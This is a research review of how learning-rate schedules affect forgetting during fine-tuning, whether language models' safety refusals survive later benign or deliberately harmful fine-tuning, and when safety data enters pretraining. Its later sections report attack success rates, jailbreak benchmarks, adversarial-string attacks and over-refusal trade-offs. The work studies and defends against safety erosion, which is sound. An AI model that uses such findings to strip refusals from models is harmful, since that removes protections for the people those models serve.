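where $\lambda$ here is the effective size of each step, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and data. Smaller steps shrink only the second term, so even a tiny rate doesn't guarantee that nothing is lost. A related result concerns hard tokens, the ones to which the model gives low probability. The largest safe step is proportional to $1/\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the number of hard tokens per example. Cutting the hard tokens from 100 to 4 would therefore allow steps five times as large. This fits another of their experiments, on classifying shopping results. When the training answers contained only a label, without any reasoning, a rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ did about as well as $10^{-6}$.

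Some of what looks like lost ability may be a change in how the model answers. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, most of the damage appeared on tests that required written answers, such as code or mathematical solutions, while multiple-choice scores were fairly stable. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, found that after fine-tuning on short factual answers, a model's responses on an instruction-following test shrank from about 1,720 characters to 570, which could by itself break many of the instructions. The 31-point difference in Lin and colleagues' experiment probably exaggerates how much knowledge the models lost, since the tests in that average also require written answers.

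A low learning rate can also protect a skill learned in an earlier round of fine-tuning. Joshi and colleagues trained a model on chemistry questions and then on tool use. With aggressive settings in the second stage, the model reached 64% on tool use but forgot much of the chemistry. When they lowered the learning rate and batch size in that stage alone, the model kept both skills.

### When the new task is hard

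The trade-off between learning the new task and keeping general ability is much worse for some tasks. Joshi and colleagues tried 21 combinations of learning rate and batch size on each of three tasks, with two passes over the data in every run. The table compares the best run that lost no more than about 2 points of general ability with the run that did best on the new task. All figures are in percentage points.

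| New task | Gain, with little forgetting allowed | Gain, best run on the new task | General ability lost in that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 34.6 | 36.8 | 8.5 |
| Tool use | 25.1 | 28.5 | 2.7 |
| Bar exam questions | 7.3 | 23.3 | 9.9 |

For chemistry, the last 2 points of improvement came with a loss of about 7 points of general ability. For the bar exam, avoiding forgetting meant giving up two-thirds of the improvement. This trade-off depends on the training method as well as the task. Self-distillation fine-tuning, in which the model trains on its own answers under the guidance of a copy of itself that is shown the correct answer, gained 26.7 points on the bar exam and lost only 5.4 points of general ability.

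Learning new facts involves the same trade-off between learning and forgetting. Prashant and colleagues taught models about 200 invented authors. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B answered 53.5% of multiple-choice questions about them correctly. Fine-tuning at the learning rate that worked best for the new task raised this to 83.5% but lowered the model's average score on four general benchmarks by 9.6 points. At a learning rate low enough to avoid most of the forgetting, the model answered only 65.8% of the questions correctly.

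These runs were limited to five passes over the data, so the low-rate model may have needed more time. Low rates succeeded when Marek and colleagues let their runs continue until they reached the target. But Joshi and colleagues found that a third pass at a low rate helped only slightly, and the result was still worse than two passes at a higher rate. More passes over a small dataset also encourage memorization, so extra training time can't always replace a higher rate.

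In one experiment, the lower learning rate was worse in both respects. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) describes Qwen3-14B-Base, a base model with 14 billion parameters, after brief fine-tuning on reasoning examples.

| Training | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | IFEval (instruction following) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 64.2% |
| $5\times10^{-5}$, one pass | 44.3% | 54.3% |
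| $10^{-5}$, one pass | 28.7% | 40.5% |
| $10^{-5}$, two passes | 39.0% | 41.6% |

The low-rate model may have picked up the style of the reasoning examples before it learned to use that style well. If so, its instruction following might recover with longer training, but the second pass hardly helped. This result comes from a single model and dataset, and most of the evidence suggests that lower rates are safer, but it is a reason not to assume that they always are.

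Using old data in later training can ease the trade-off between training quickly and retaining what the model already learned. When Marek and colleagues mixed English text into the Spanish fine-tuning, their small models could train at a high learning rate, finish much sooner and avoid most of the forgetting. Developers who don't have the original data can use text that the model generates itself. Given only the marker that opens a document, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct produced text resembling its pretraining data. Penalizing changes in its predictions on that text almost eliminated forgetting while it learned Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. The penalty works less well when a model has no spare capacity. A 6-million-parameter model pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could not improve at Spanish without losing some English, even with the penalty.

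### The shape of the fine-tuning schedule

Researchers designed fine-tuning schedules to protect old knowledge well before today's chatbots. *StatLLaMA* (2026) describes how ULMFiT, an early fine-tuning method, raised the learning rate quickly and then lowered it gradually, gave different layers different rates, and began by training only the top layers. The common schedule now is a short linear warmup followed by cosine decay.

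It isn't clear that the decay matters much. Rofin and colleagues chose a constant rate because *Unveiling the Secret Recipe* (2024), Pareja and colleagues' guide to fine-tuning small models, had found that it performs about as well as cosine. In another of the guide's comparisons, on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, a constant rate with batches of 4,000 examples beat warmup and linear decay with batches of 128 on every measure. The batches were about 30 times larger, so the schedule may explain little of the improvement. Neither result shows which schedule causes less forgetting when both models have learned the same amount.

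A rough calculation suggests that the difference is small. In the quadratic model of data placement described earlier, training adds noise to weights that the current data doesn't correct, so fine-tuning should also add noise to old skills that its data never exercises. The damage from this noise grows with $\sum\eta_t^2$, while learning along a gentle slope depends on $\sum\eta_t$. Halving a constant rate and doubling the number of steps therefore keeps the learning the same and halves the damage. With the number of steps fixed, cosine decay to zero needs twice the peak of a constant schedule to reach the same $\sum\eta_t$, and causes 1.5 times the damage. At equal peaks, cosine causes three-eighths of the damage but produces half the learning, so this comparison would make it look better at preserving skills than it is. The calculation ignores direct conflicts between new and old data,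 which may well matter more than noise.

The start of the run probably deserves more attention than the end. Representations rotate most in the first steps, and Joshi and colleagues observed that catastrophic forgetting begins early, so stopping sooner would not have prevented it. An ordinary warmup is too short to help much. In Prashant and colleagues' baseline runs, warmup covered 5% of the steps and ended within the first quarter of the first epoch.

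Their own schedule, FINCH, keeps the learning rate low while the loss on the new data is high. At each step it divides a fixed base rate by the square root of a running average of the training loss, and caps the result at $5\times10^{-5}$. If that average falls from 4 to 0.25, the rate rises fourfold, unless it reaches the cap first. The schedule resembles the loss-based warmup that Alimisis and colleagues tested in pretraining. Prashant and colleagues tested FINCH on invented facts, chemistry and Galician, with models of 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. The table combines the six results.

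| Fine-tuning schedule | Mean score on the new task | Total change in average general scores |
|---|---|---|
| Warmup and cosine, rate chosen for the new task | 78.5 | −61.9 |
| Warmup and cosine, low rate | 69.2 | −4.9 |
| FINCH | 79.6 | −3.9 |

FINCH preserved about as much as an ordinary schedule with a low learning rate, but models trained with it learned far more. On the invented facts, FINCH still made Qwen3-4B's confidence a poorer guide to its accuracy, though less so than ordinary fine-tuning did.

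The theory behind FINCH is less convincing than the results. Prashant and colleagues prove that each step's forgetting is at most about $C\eta_i\sqrt{\mathcal L_i}$, where $C$ is a constant and $\mathcal L_i$ is the loss on the current batch, because a higher loss allows a larger gradient. The proof covers plain gradient descent, but the experiments use AdamW, whose updates don't grow in proportion to the gradient. When they capped gradient size at a hundredth of the usual limit, forgetting on Qwen3-4B fell only from 9.6 points to 8.3. FINCH may work mainly because it acts as a very long warmup. They did not compare it with a plain warmup of the same length, which would have tested this.

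### Raising the rate again after a decay

In continued pretraining, a developer who wants a finished model to learn from billions of new tokens often has to raise the learning rate most of the way back to its old peak, which is commonly 10 to 100 times a typical fine-tuning rate. In 2024, Ibrahim and colleagues showed that raising the rate, decaying it again and mixing in some old data could match retraining from scratch on all the data, in models of up to 10 billion parameters.

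Raising the learning rate can make a model worse even if the data stays the same. Part of the damage is temporary. As in the river valley example, the excess loss that decay removed returns at once, and another decay removes it again. A test just after the rate goes up therefore overstates what the model has permanently lost. The damage may be greater if the developer discards the optimizer's saved averages, since AdamW's first step then moves nearly every weight by the full learning rate, however small its gradient. The loss around a decayed model may also curve too sharply for training to be stable at the old peak rate.

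Other learned material can stay lost even after the learning rate next decays. Under AdamW with a weight decay of 0.1, 20,000 further steps at $3\times10^{-4}$ shrink the direct contribution of all earlier updates to about 55% of its size. At a tenth of that rate, 94% would remain. New updates also overwrite old ones. If the data mixture hasn't changed, the model keeps relearning grammar, common facts and anything else that still appears often, but not a document that appeared only in the first run. The Hubble models forgot planted passages in this way while the surrounding web text stayed the same. The average loss on general text could return to its old level without revealing this forgetting.

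Evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Wen and colleagues' resumed WSD runs showed little or no penalty, but they judged the runs by overall loss, which would not reveal whether the model had forgotten individual documents. Bergsma and colleagues' resumed model got worse at mathematics at the highest learning rate they tried, even though the data was rich in mathematics.

Developers can avoid the jump in learning rate by continuing from a checkpoint saved before the decay, when the rate was still high. Most people who adapt an open model have only the final weights. They can use a lower rate and accept slower learning, or use a high rate and mix in text from earlier training or text generated by the model itself.

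## Whether refusals survive later fine-tuning

A developer who fine-tunes a model usually tests the new task and perhaps some general skills, and can easily miss a loss of refusals. In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave more harmful answers after fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of harmless everyday instructions. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reviews later work that found similar losses in newer Llama and Mistral models, and after fine-tuning on school mathematics.

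Researchers disagree about why models lose refusals during later fine-tuning. Some think the loss is inherent in learning a new task, because refusals depend on a small part of the model that almost any further training disturbs. Others blame poor training settings, especially a learning rate that is too high. If the second group is right, a developer can keep most refusals without extra safety data by using gentler settings, such as a lower learning rate.

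### Better settings on the same data

*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) makes the main case that poor training settings cause models to lose refusals during fine-tuning. The paper varies these settings on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and its comparison of methods also includes three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and Phi-3 models. The benign datasets are the instruction collections Dolly (about 15,000 examples) and Alpaca (about 50,000), plus samples of similar size from ORCA.

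They started from Qi and colleagues' settings, a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ and small batches. On the 7-billion-parameter model they tried rates of $10^{-5}$, $2\times10^{-5}$ and $5\times10^{-5}$, and batches of 16, 64 and 256 examples. They also tried gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients from several batches (here up to 20) before each update. On the one-billion-parameter model the rates ranged from $2\times10^{-8}$ to $2\times10^{-6}$. Models learn more slowly at gentler settings, so they trained for more passes over the data and checked usefulness with MT-Bench, a conversation test that a judge model scores out of 10.

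After fine-tuning on Dolly with the original settings, the 7-billion-parameter model gave unsafe answers to 83 of 520 harmful requests, an attack success rate of 16.0%. With the best settings, it gave 24 unsafe answers (4.6%). Its MT-Bench score was also higher with the best settings, at 4.89 compared with 4.46, so it had not kept its refusals by failing to learn. On Alpaca, the attack success rate fell from 18.5% to 8.1%, with a slightly lower MT-Bench score. At a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, the refusals disappeared early in training, and the number of passes through the data made little difference after that.

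It is less clear why the gentler settings work. Gradient accumulation has nearly the same effect as a larger batch, and both reduce the number of updates. One pass over Dolly takes about 900 updates with batches of 16 and 56 with batches of 256. Some of the protection may come from changing the weights less often, rather than from the smoother learning that Kim and colleagues emphasize. The shape of the schedule can't explain any of the protection, because every run used the same staircase schedule, with the rate cut by 15% at each step down.

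The data mattered at least as much as the settings. After fine-tuning on ORCA, the attack success rate was 0% with 15,000 examples and 0.2% with 50,000, and the models scored about as well on MT-Bench as the one trained on Alpaca. A model can evidently learn to follow new instructions without losing its refusals. Kim and colleagues checked whether ORCA resembled safety data more closely than the other collections did, but the similarity was too slight to explain the low attack success rates convincingly.

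Fraser and colleagues kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the answers with ones their one-billion-parameter Llama model had written. Fine-tuning on these did far less damage than fine-tuning on the original answers. The number of updates was similar, so the damage seems to come from learning unfamiliar content or an unfamiliar style. ORCA's answers came from GPT-4 and were perhaps already close to how a chat model writes.

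### Averaging the weights

Kim and colleagues also propose keeping a moving average of the weights during fine-tuning. With $\theta_t$ for the weights after step $t$, the average is

$$\bar\theta_t = \beta\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\theta_t$$

where $\beta$ sets how much of the old average to keep, and the average starts at the original model. On Dolly, averaging at every step with $\beta = 0.25$ lowered the attack success rate to 2.7%, at an MT-Bench score of 4.33. With $\beta = 0.4$ the rate fell to zero, but so much of the new learning went with it that the score dropped to 3.29. Averaging only every tenth step barely helped.

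The formula does not explain these results. After $t$ steps the original model's share of the average is $\beta^t$, which for $\beta = 0.25$ is about one part in a million after ten steps. In a run of hundreds of steps, the average would be almost identical to the final weights of ordinary fine-tuning. Suppose instead that each step starts from the average. If $\Delta_t$ is the optimizer's update, then

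$$\bar\theta_t = \beta\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\beta)(\bar\theta_{t-1}+\Delta_t) = \bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\Delta_t$$

and the method just lowers the learning rate by a quarter. Neither version should take the attack success rate from 16% to under 3%.

The paper also says the method brings the original model's parameters into the updates. If the code pulled the weights back towards the original model at every step, that would explain both the strong effect and why averaging less often worked so poorly. It would also fit the finding that mixing the original weights back in after training helped. The results are promising, but a developer who implements the printed formula may not reproduce them. The paper also gives $\beta$ as 0.1 in one place and 0.25 in another.

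### What the keyword test misses

The headline figures come from keyword matching. An answer counts as safe if it contains any phrase from a list, such as "I cannot" or "I apologize", and as unsafe otherwise. The list also includes "illegal" and "Hello!", so a model could give harmful instructions, mention that they are illegal, and pass. The test can also count a safe answer as unsafe. One sample answer in the paper responds to a request for help with fake news by urging the reader to check facts, but contains none of the listed phrases.

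Kim and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). On Dolly, better settings lowered the average from 1.59 to 1.34. Measured from the minimum score of 1, that is a 43% reduction, compared with 71% by keyword matching. Both measures show an improvement, but the headline keyword-matching figure probably exaggerates it.

Results on other tests are mixed. The main results come from AdvBench, a set of 520 direct harmful requests. WildJailbreak contains disguised harmful requests and harmless prompts for checking whether a model is still useful.

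| Model and test, after fine-tuning on Dolly | Original settings | Best settings | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, AdvBench, % unsafe | 16.0 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, WildJailbreak, % unsafe | 57.5 | 48.9 | 37.3 |
| Llama-2-7B, harmless prompts, score | 80.5 | 74.8 | 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, AdvBench, % unsafe | 63.5 | 13.3 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, WildJailbreak, % unsafe | 83.1 | 66.7 | 70.6 |
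| Qwen2.5-3B, harmless prompts, score | 88.6 | 80.0 | 87.6 |
| Phi-3, AdvBench, % unsafe | 49.0 | 18.3 | 1.5 |
| Phi-3, WildJailbreak, % unsafe | 80.0 | 65.7 | 49.4 |
| Phi-3, harmless prompts, score | 82.9 | 77.6 | 78.6 |

Better settings helped all three models a great deal on direct requests and much less on disguised ones. The comparison omits the models' scores before fine-tuning, so we can't tell how many of the WildJailbreak failures predate it. All three models also did 5 to 9 points worse on harmless prompts with the best settings, so part of the gain may be over-refusal. If Kim and colleagues picked the best settings by AdvBench score, that score would be inflated, and the other tests would be a fairer guide.

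Keyword matching is sometimes more reliable than this. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, searched the first 300 characters of each answer for ten refusal phrases and compared the results with those of WildGuard, a trained classifier. The two methods agreed on 97% to 99% of answers. The difference between their two main models was 9.3 points by keyword and 8.2 by classifier. A short, strict list seems good enough for comparing similar models, though it doesn't measure how harmful an answer is.

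### The case that the loss is inherent

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, report much heavier losses. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples, then used a judge model to score the fine-tuned models' answers to harmful requests. The table also includes LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources by freezing the original weights and training small matrices added to them.

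| Model and method | Unsafe answers, %: before | After 100 | After 5,000 | MMLU: before | After 100 | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all weights | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 68.6 | 55.0 | 28.0 |
| Llama, LoRA | 6.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 | 68.6 | 68.2 | 65.3 |
| Qwen, all weights | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 74.3 | 69.7 | 50.6 |
| Qwen, LoRA | 7.3 | 4.5 | 9.1 | 74.3 | 74.2 | 71.7 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that refusals are unusually fragile, because training on a hundred ordinary examples removed most of them but much less of the models' knowledge. But every full fine-tuning run used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, the rate at which Kim and colleagues also saw refusals disappear early. MMLU questions have four options, so a score of 28 is close to guessing. A developer would reject a model that had lost nearly all its measured knowledge, whatever had happened to its refusals. These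 runs show that benign data can remove refusals very quickly at a high learning rate, but they are poor evidence that training on benign data inevitably does so.

The base model also matters. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 random Alpaca examples in control runs. Its harmfulness on a five-point scale was 1.18 before and 1.13 afterwards, while its MT-Bench score fell from 5.4 to 3.6. The model kept its refusals while its general quality declined, the reverse of the pattern in Llama-3.1.

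Most of that paper concerns fine-tuning data chosen to do damage. Even with such data, the learning rate made a large difference, with harmfulness rising as the rate increased and levelling off above $5\times10^{-5}$. Guan and colleagues agree with Kim and colleagues on using a lower rate, which they suggest as a simple precaution.

#### Why gentle training might still fail

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for the inherent view. Even if the first updates avoid the directions in weight space that refusals depend on, the curvature of the new task's loss gradually bends the path towards them. The paper derives a damage that grows with the fourth power of training time. A simple version of the calculation shows where the fourth power comes from. Let the curvature push the weights with a constant strength $a$. After training time $\tau$ they have moved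 $s = \tfrac12 a\tau^2$ in a direction where the refusal loss has curvature $h$, so that loss has risen by

$$\tfrac12 h s^2 = \tfrac18\,h\,a^2\,\tau^4$$

In idealized theories of this kind, training time is the sum of the learning rates over all steps, and doubling it multiplies the damage by 16. Halving the learning rate therefore greatly reduces the damage if the number of steps stays the same, but does not help if the developer doubles the steps to learn the same amount. This conflicts with the practical advice to use a low rate and train for longer. Experiments by Kim and colleagues favour that advice, but they matched models by MT-Bench score instead of total learning rate, so they do not test the theory directly.

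Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, followed the weights of Qwen3-8B during fine-tuning on 5,000 examples from Dolly. They first found the direction $\hat V$ that leads from the original model to a deliberately harmful copy, then measured how far the weights had drifted along it:

$$p(t) = \langle \theta_t - \theta_0,\ \hat V\rangle$$

The drift grew throughout training, even though the data was harmless. It rose quickly from 0 to about 6 while a safety score fell only from 5 to 4. Then the drift slowed, but the score dropped below 1. The model seems to tolerate drift up to a threshold, beyond which small changes make it much less safe.

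If that pattern is general, both sides could be partly right. Fine-tuning on this kind of data would always push the model toward losing its refusals, and the settings would determine whether it loses them before training ends. LoRA fits this reading, since it protected Llama-3.1 almost completely after 100 examples but not after 5,000. A single run can't show whether a lower learning rate prevents the loss or only delays it.

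Fine-tuning at a low learning rate doesn't guarantee that refusals survive. Lu and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter models to refuse, then applied preference training for helpfulness at a rate of only $5\times10^{-7}$. Refusals of harmful requests fell by 32 percentage points in the version whose pretraining had ended on web text. They also fell at $2\times10^{-7}$, but by less. Reinforcement learning on simple arithmetic lowered the same model's refusals by 17 points, even though the reward had nothing to do with safety. These models had seen only about 50 billion tokens in pretraining, far fewer than a released model. Versions pretrained on 4 trillion tokens still refused nearly every AdvBench request after the same preference training.

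#### Distance and curvature

Kim and colleagues found that models whose weights had moved further from the original tended to give more unsafe answers. But penalizing large weight changes lowered the attack success rate only from 16.0% to 14.4% on Dolly, and not at all on Alpaca. Lu and colleagues compared two models whose weights moved almost exactly the same distance in preference training, and one lost 8 points more of its refusals than the other. The direction of movement clearly matters too, so the drift measured by Wang and colleagues is more informative than total distance.

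Refusals seem easier to disrupt than general ability. When Kim and colleagues added random noise to the weights of an aligned model, it stopped refusing at a noise level that only slightly reduced its usefulness. Random noise has no preferred direction, so this supports the idea that refusals occupy a narrower region of weight space.

Guo and colleagues directly measured the curvature around refusals, which the experiments on decay and sharpness had not done. They used the Fisher information, a close relative of the Hessian, on harmful requests paired with refusals. Extra safety training on 10,000 examples made the sharpest direction about a hundred times flatter in most layers of the Llama model. Yet fine-tuning on 100 benign examples still raised its rate of unsafe answers from 0% to 60%. During that fine-tuning, the sharpness of refusals rose elevenfold in one part of the last layer, while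 the sharpness for science questions rose 1.2-fold.

A flat starting point gave little protection, but the measure of flatness has a weakness. It uses the gradient of the log probability of a refusal, which shrinks towards zero as the model becomes certain to refuse. A very confident model therefore looks flat even if a small change to its weights would remove its refusals. Using a sharpness-aware optimizer in the later run helped more in some cases. It cut unsafe answers after 100 examples from 64% to 33% in Qwen, but only from 75% to 63% in Llama.

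#### How much of the refusal remains

In experiments by Guo and colleagues, fine-tuning probably suppressed refusals more than it erased them. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, 10 safety examples were enough to bring unsafe answers back to 0%, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. This is much faster than learning to refuse from scratch. In the version with the most safety training, making the model begin its answer with an apology reduced unsafe answers from 60% to 2% without changing its weights.

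Copying the final layer's activations from before the fine-tuning into the fine-tuned model also restored 97% of its preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the final layer's activations almost completely determine the next token. Copying them would restore nearly any behaviour, wherever the damage had occurred.

Adding a small amount of safety data at the end of fine-tuning is therefore an easy precaution for developers. Kim and colleagues found that mixing safety examples into the Dolly dataset worked about as well as the best settings, with an attack success rate of 4.8%. Someone who fine-tunes a model without testing its refusals doesn't get this benefit, because the suppressed behaviour doesn't return on its own.

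### How noisy the measurements are

Most of these comparisons rest on one or two fine-tuning runs per setting. Fraser and colleagues tested how misleading so few runs can be. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on Dolly and Alpaca at a fixed learning rate, using five random seeds for each combination and saving a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. Including the runs on self-written answers, they tested 150 checkpoints on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe instructions.

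In the worst case, changing only the seed moved a Llama model's compliance from 73% of the instructions to 82%. Answers also varied when the same model received the same instructions again, because chat models normally generate text partly at random. More of this randomness raised average compliance in the Llama models, but a researcher with only one seed could have concluded the opposite.

The improvement from 16.0% to 4.6% that Kim and colleagues report on Dolly is larger than this spread, and they saw reductions in several models, so noise is unlikely to explain it. Differences of a few points between methods could be noise. If refusals collapse suddenly at an edge, as in the run Wang and colleagues followed, results should vary most near that edge, which is also where comparing settings would be most interesting.

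The rise in compliance in these experiments is somewhat hard to interpret. Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but the paper links to the versions that Meta and Mistral released without instruction tuning. If they used those versions, some of the rise came from the models learning to follow instructions at all. The variation between seeds is a problem either way.

Even a precise refusal rate doesn't show what the answers contain. Some of the "harmful" responses that Fraser and colleagues collected were useless or nearly harmless, while others were vicious. Lu and colleagues found that the model that kept more of its refusals also refused more borderline but safe requests, and a harm classifier found at most a weak difference between the two models' outputs. How durable refusals appear also depends on the settings of the later run, so a claim that they "survive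 fine-tuning" means little unless it includes those settings.

### The schedule of the safety training itself

The experiments above vary the intensity of the later fine-tuning. A separate question is whether the learning rate schedule used in safety training affects how well refusals survive it. A direct test would run the same safety training twice, once at a constant learning rate and once with decay, and then give both models the same benign fine-tuning. No published study appears to have done this.

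Developers know that the learning rate used in safety training affects the resulting model. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) uses a rate of $10^{-6}$ when updating all the weights in refusal training, because much higher rates tend to cause catastrophic forgetting. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) found that the rate affected the balance between safety and over-refusal more than extra training did. Both results describe the model immediately after safety training, so they don't show whether refusals survive later fine-tuning.

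Linear or cosine decay to zero halves the sum of the learning rates, much as a shorter run would, so experiments that vary the amount of safety training are a useful comparison. Guo and colleagues safety-trained models on either 256 or 10,000 examples, with the same peak rate and number of passes, so the larger set gave about forty times as many updates. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, 86% of the Llama models' answers were unsafe with the smaller set and 60% with the larger, compared with 72% and 68% for the Qwen models. If forty times as much safety training helps this little, the twofold difference between a constant and a decayed rate would probably be hard to detect.

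*LoX* (2025) found a clearer benefit from increasing the safety data. Models trained on 65,600 safety examples were safer after fine-tuning on school mathematics than models trained on 22,500. The fine-tuning in that study may have been milder, allowing the earlier safety training to make more of a difference.

Decay could also affect durability through sharpness, but safety runs are probably too short for sharpness to increase much. In a run of a few hundred or a few thousand steps, decay would mostly remove noise, which should make refusals slightly more reliable. Decay in the safety run therefore probably does little harm to durability and may help a little. This conclusion is inferred from experiments on other kinds of training, and a single good experiment could overturn it.

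An experiment on how learning rate schedules affect refusals needs to measure them after later fine-tuning as well as at the end of safety training. Lu and colleagues compared models that differed only in which text came last in pretraining. The models were within about a point of each other on refusals before preference training, but lost refusals at quite different rates afterwards. A fair test would start from two models with matching refusal rates on both harmful and harmless requests, fine-tune both at several learning rates, and compare their refusals once they have learned the new task equally well.

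Comparing two schedules would also need many runs. In the worst case that Fraser and colleagues saw, results varied by 9 points across five seeds, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4 points. With five seeds per schedule, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 2.5 points, so even a true difference of 5 points would be borderline.

### Unwanted behaviours

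Later training can also fail to remove behaviours that a developer wants gone. Guan and colleagues took models that had already become less safe and fine-tuned them on 2,000 ordinary examples at several learning rates. Much of the harmful behaviour survived. Higher rates removed it faster when the new data was clinical questions, which were unlike anything in the earlier run, but more slowly when the new data came from the same source as the earlier data.

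Guan and colleagues attribute the first result to forgetting and the second to overfitting. Both explanations are plausible, but the study used only two datasets. The result on clinical questions fits the idea that later training overwrites any behaviour its data doesn't support, wanted or unwanted. If so, a low learning rate that preserves refusals would also preserve unwanted behaviour, and a developer who inherits a model with both couldn't rely on the learning rate to keep one and remove the other.

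## Introducing safety data early or late in pretraining

Most developers teach refusals in a short run after pretraining, and later fine-tuning can remove them quickly. Developers could instead start teaching them during pretraining, when the learning rate is high and the model is still learning everything else. A behaviour learned that way might involve more of the network and last longer. The Hubble experiments give some reason to doubt this, because models forgot text inserted in the first quarter of training once it stopped appearing in the data.

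### Starting at different points in pretraining

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested when to introduce safety data, using models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 600 billion tokens. The models received safety data from the start of training, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. Until then, each model saw only text rated as safe.

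The safety data follows a recipe from *Safety Pretraining*, a 2025 paper by Maini and others. A language model rewrote harmful web pages to keep the useful facts and explain the danger, and the most harmful pages became conversations in which the assistant refuses. In one of two sets of runs, a special tag also marked harmful text. Maini and others used their full recipe from the start of pretraining and lowered the attack success rate on standard benchmarks from 38.8% to 8.4%.

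Sam and colleagues measured safety after pretraining, after instruction tuning that included refusals, and after one further training pass over the GSM8k mathematics problems. They generated answers with ordinary sampling, which picks each token from the ten most probable, and with SafeBeam, which develops ten candidate answers at once and repeatedly drops the half most likely to produce the tag next.

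| Tested after | Safest start, ordinary sampling | Safest start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| Instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning on GSM8k | 20%, possibly tied with another start | 0% |

They plot the attack success rates without printing the values, so the size of these differences is hard to judge. They also describe the last result under ordinary sampling inconsistently, giving the best start as 20% in the main text, 0% or 20% in the figure caption, and 20% to 60% in the abstract. All three include 20%, but it is unclear whether starting at 0% or 60% came closer to matching its result. The error bars cover only repeated sampling, and there seems to be just one pretraining run for each start time and type of data, so a small lead could be due to chance.

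The best time to introduce safety data also depended on the attack. When Sam and colleagues searched for strings of characters that would make each model comply, models that received safety data from 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining resisted better under SafeBeam than the model that received it from the beginning. Under ordinary sampling, the start time made no noticeable difference against this attack.

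They suggest that a model that already knows the language can build safety into stable representations, while one that sees safety data from the start learns shallower rules. Their measurements of those representations don't clearly support this. The earlier the safety data started, the better a simple classifier could separate safe from harmful text using the model's internal activations. That fits the SafeBeam results, but under ordinary sampling, the model whose activations best separated the two was not the safest.

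Introducing the safety data later also lowered the base models' scores on TriviaQA, a test of general facts, from 12.7% with a 0% start to 10.0% with a 20% start and 5.8% with a 60% start. The rewritten pages may have contained facts that the safe-only text lacked. If so, some of the differences in safety could come from greater knowledge of harmful subjects rather than from earlier training to refuse.

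Once the safety data started, it continued to the end of pretraining, so these runs compare longer and shorter periods of safety training. They don't show whether the effect of early safety data lasts without more of it later. *Beyond Safe Data*, a 2026 paper on models of the same size, has the same limitation. Its method inserts short comments on the safety of the preceding text throughout pretraining, which made fine-tuning attacks less successful. Spreading safety data through pretraining does seem to help, but these results don't show that the early data is responsible.

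### Mixing post-training data into pretraining

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, controlled the amount of data more carefully but studied general skills rather than refusals. They pretrained 135-million-parameter models on about 10 billion tokens, post-trained them on a smaller dataset, then fine-tuned them on a third dataset. They varied how much of the post-training data also appeared in pretraining, from none to one full pass.

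In the first experiment, the models were post-trained on text about music until the loss on held-out music text stopped improving, then fine-tuned on chemistry. After post-training, all the models predicted music text about equally well, whether or not they had seen any in pretraining. After fine-tuning on chemistry, the models with more early exposure to music had forgotten less of it, a difference that a developer who tested only the post-trained models would have missed.

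These models had also been trained on more music text in total. Feng and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which every model trained on the music data exactly once, with the data split between pretraining and post-training. Moving more of it into pretraining made the model worse at music immediately after post-training but better at it after the chemistry fine-tuning.

They conclude that the best split lies between the two extremes. This makes sense for a developer who cares about performance both before and after fine-tuning. The case for a split is less clear for retention alone, because they also report that retention improved consistently as the share of data in pretraining rose, which would favour putting all of it there. There is firmer evidence that saving all the data for post-training was not best for retention.

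Feng and colleagues tried many learning rates in post-training and fine-tuning to check that this did not depend on one choice of settings. Early exposure improved the best available trade-offs between the new task and the old one in all four combinations of music, chemistry and instruction data. At one billion parameters, it helped again when music was the post-training data, but made no noticeable difference to this trade-off with FLAN, an older instruction dataset. It did help with the newer Tülu-3 instruction data. Tülu-3 contains some safety examples, so this test is the closest to refusals, but they measured average loss on the whole mixture, which could have changed little even if refusals had disappeared.

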